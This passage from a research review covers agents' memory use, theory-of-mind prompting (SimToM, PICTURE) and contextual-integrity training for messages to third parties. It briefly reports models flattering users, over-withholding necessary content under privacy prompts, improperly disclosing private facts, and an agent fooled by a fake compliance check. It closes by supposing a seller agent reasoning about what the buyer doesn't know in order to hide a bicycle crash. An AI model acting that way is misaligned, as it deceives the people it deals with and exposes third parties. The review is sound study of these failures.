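The paper reports that the flexible headings reduced leakage by an average of 8.8%. This figure is in percentage points, since leakage fell from 69% to 55% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 80% to 66.5% for Qwen3 235B. The reduction is about 16% of the starting rate.

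Headings are easy to add and made the models slightly better at using helpful memories, but they hardly affected sycophancy, which stayed around 95%. Telling the models to ignore memories unless they were clearly necessary reduced leakage much more than headings did. The two sentences that Yoon and colleagues added to the prompt for letters to officials had a similar effect. The instruction to ignore memories also made the models miss more of the helpful ones, and filtering by similarity made the models miss most of the helpful ones.

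These answers all went to the user. For an agent that acts on other people, grouping memories by person might make more sense. Under topic headings, the user's love of coffee could end up under "personal" and his father's tea under "social", with nothing to show which matters for the Leeds order. Headings such as "About the user" and "About his father" would make that clearer. Each preference could also carry a note on where it applies, such as "likes jokes in replies to him". This proposal would need a test in which the user and his father want different things.

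Developers could also train models on people's judgements of when memories help. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model wrote one answer with some of the person's memories and the other without them. The researchers picked pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference. When the model had ordinary instructions, people preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9% of the time. When the prompt encouraged the model to personalise wherever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

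Among the comparisons where people had a clear preference, GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose the answer personalised with memories 67.2% of the time, while people chose it 45.0%. A developer who used such a judge in training would reward the model for using memories where people don't want them. This is one way the habit that Yoon and colleagues suspect could arise.

The researchers therefore built a *reward model*, which predicts which answer a person will prefer. A language model compared each pair of answers on about a dozen features, such as length and unwarranted assumptions about the user, and a statistical model learned from people's choices how much each feature mattered. The reward model predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences correctly, compared with 58.1% for the GPT-5.2 judge and 55.0% for always picking the answer without memories. This is close to the best that could be expected,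 since people who repeated the comparison three days later kept a strong preference only 73.9% of the time. But the two most influential features were the number of headings and the length.

Nobody has yet trained an assistant with this reward model. It would probably improve answers to the user, but it predicts only what the user prefers. A user who enjoys being called "Rambo" might well choose a letter to a tax official signed that way, and the study did not ask any tax officials what they would prefer.

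### Prompts about what another person knows

Prompts can also make a model consider someone else's point of view. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a prompting method for stories in which a character has a false belief. In one story, Liam sees a radish in a crate and leaves, and Owen then moves it to a bottle. Liam will look for it in the crate, but models often answered "the bottle" because the radish was there.

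SimToM uses two separate prompts. In the first, the model is given the story and lists the events Liam knows about. In the second, it is given only those events and predicts where he will look, so the second prompt doesn't mention the bottle. On false-belief questions from the ToMi benchmark, GPT-4 scored 25.5% when it answered directly, 74.25% when it reasoned step by step and 87.75% with SimToM. The researchers tried combining both steps in a single prompt only on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it worked much less well.

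SimToM's first step can remove too much or too little of the story. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) checked 50 questions that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered with SimToM. In 30% of them, the model treated something the character knew as unknown, and in 18% it treated something the character didn't know as known. Jeon and Lee's method leaves the story intact, asks the model to work out what the character does and doesn't know, and adds the instruction "Think step by step". The model might write, "Liam does not know that Owen moved the radish." A second prompt then extracts the answer. This reduced the two kinds of mistake to 6% and 2%.

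Across four models and three benchmarks, PICTURE scored an average of 7.3 percentage points higher on false-belief questions than the best rival method in each case. GPT-4o's score on questions about conversations that people leave and rejoin rose from 79.6% to 91.5%. The four models are old, but the method also helped three newer small ones. On questions about what a character wants, GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 61.1% to 63.0%. Agents often need to know what people want, so the large gains may not carry over to tasks such as buying presents.

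Both ideas could help with a message to someone else. A developer could show the draft to a second copy of the model that has the German driver's conventions but not the user's original message, and ask it when the driver will arrive. If the draft contains *halb sechs*, the copy should answer 5:30, and ordinary code can compare that with the 6:30 the user meant. Hiding the user's wording prevents it from influencing the answer, as in SimToM. A separate conversation also avoids the problem Guo and colleagues found in the director task. The second copy still needs the right conventions, and if it guesses them from the driver's name, it will stereotype him.

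### Training with contextual integrity

Research on privacy offers the best-tested way to train a model to consider other people's circumstances. Under *contextual integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which people share it. For example, a patient can tell a doctor's office about an illness to book an appointment, but the office would break those norms if it told the patient's employer.

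In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Lan, Inan and colleagues trained models to make such judgements. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (Lan, 2026) gives the details. GPT-4 wrote 729 examples: 590 for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for the final test. Each contains a task, such as writing a message, and a mix of facts the task requires and facts the model should keep private. The model has to reason about each fact before it writes.

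During training, the model writes several answers to the same task, a program scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that beat the group's average. Let *A* be the set of keywords from the required facts and *D* the set from the restricted ones. The reward is

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

where "present" means that the keyword appears in the answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. If an answer includes three of four required keywords and one of two restricted ones, it scores 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Leaving everything out scores 0, so the model can't do well just by saying nothing.

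On the final test, the share of answers that included everything required and nothing restricted rose from 29.7% to 48.4% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 24.5% to 73.4% for Mistral 7B. PrivacyLens was a harder test because its tasks are longer and involve tools.

| Model | Leakage before | Leakage with a reasoning prompt | Leakage after training | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
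| Mistral 7B | 47.9% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 1.78 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3% | 44.8% | 33.7% | 1.99 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 21.3% | 18.5% | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9% | 42.8% | 33.9% | 2.37 | 2.30 |

*Results on PrivacyLens, from Microsoft. Helpfulness runs from 0 to 3.*

Training helped three of the four models, with little change in helpfulness. For Mistral, the prompt alone reduced leakage slightly more than training did, but helpfulness fell to 1.17. Llama leaked little to begin with, perhaps because it often failed to do the task. These are small models from 2024, and a reward based on keywords doesn't measure whether the message is any good.

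A model with this training could still make the 6 a.m. call, since using the user's time zone reveals nothing private. But the reward is easy to adapt by making "9 a.m. Pacific" the required entry for that call and "9 a.m. Eastern" the restricted one. As in a test, the examples would also need to include calls where the user's time zone is the right one to use.

A study using pictures suggests that fairly light training can correct a model's tendency to answer from its own viewpoint. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) trained an older open model, LLaVA 1.5 13B, with special tokens that represent the position of a person's body. On one small test, its accuracy on pictures where the person faced a different way from the viewer rose from 0% to 100%. The untrained model already had internal signals about the person's orientation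 but didn't use them to answer. It is unknown whether anything similar holds for letters and phone calls.

### A reward that includes the recipient

Keyword checks work for time zones, but people have to judge the tone of a refusal. The closest work seems to be *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which trained models with a reward based on human annotations about privacy. In three models, the share of responses that leaked nothing and left out nothing necessary rose by 8.4 to 14.8 percentage points, but only to about 30%. No study seems to have trained an agent on the judgement of the people who receive its messages.

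One proposal is to divide the score by detail. Let *s<sub>i</sub>* be a score from 0 to 1 for detail *i*, given by the person whose context should govern it. With *n* details, the reward would be

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

For the offer to the buyer in Munich, the user would score the price and the delivery date, and a German reader would score the language and the form of address. The buyer's opinion of the price wouldn't count. Averaging these scores has a flaw, because an agent that gave away the user's money could still score 0.75 if its German was perfect. The reward should therefore be zero if the agent breaks a limit the user has set.

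The scheme requires someone to decide in advance who governs each detail, which is difficult when people disagree. It also requires real recipients, at least to check the model judges. Recipients like flattery as much as users do, so a model trained on their scores might learn to flatter them too.

### Over-correction, private facts and false claims

Every remedy here can overcorrect. CIMemories, a study of what models reveal from stored memories, found that privacy prompts made models share everything or nothing, according to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026). *PrivacyAlign* reports a milder trade-off. A privacy prompt reduced Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8% of responses, but responses that left out something necessary rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. An agent strongly instructed to suit the recipient might likewise drop the bold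 type that the tax official would find useful, or treat the buyer's view of the price as a norm to respect.

Adapting to people also requires information about them, which they may never have agreed to give. To buy the right bread, the agent has to know that the user's father has coeliac disease. The father presumably told his son so that he could feed him safely. By the standard of contextual integrity, the agent can use the fact to order a gluten-free loaf, but it shouldn't mention the diagnosis to the shop or in a letter to a cousin. Keeping such facts for later increases the risk of improper disclosure. In CIMemories, GPT-5's rate of improper disclosures rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times.

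An agent can often do its task with less information about other people. When scheduling a meeting with a customer, for example, it needs her time zone but not her address, and it can ask whether Friday suits her without guessing her religion. A company whose agents serve millions of users could also build a profile of someone who has never used the product by combining what different users say about that person. Keeping facts about third parties within one user's account, and deleting them when the task is over, would limit this. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also includes a warning that predicting what someone wants isn't the same as having their consent to collect or disclose personal information.

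Once an agent adapts to what other people say about their circumstances, some of them will lie. A buyer might write, "Here the seller always pays for shipping," or "Our law requires a copy of your passport." In Liu's negotiation tests, a fake compliance check fooled one agent, though invented policies had little effect. An agent trained to respect local norms might be easier to fool. How carefully the agent checks a claim should depend on what the claim would change. If the buyer says she prefers Spanish or is free after ten, the agent can believe her, because a lie would do the user very little harm. If her claim would affect money, legal rights or private information, the agent should check it against a source she doesn't control or ask the user.

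The agent can also misuse what it learns. Jeon and Lee warn that models that reason better about false beliefs could exploit those beliefs in deceptive or persuasive chatbots. When the agent is selling the bicycle, a prompt like PICTURE's might lead it to write, "The buyer does not know about the crash." That sentence could help it answer her question honestly or work out what it can hide from her.
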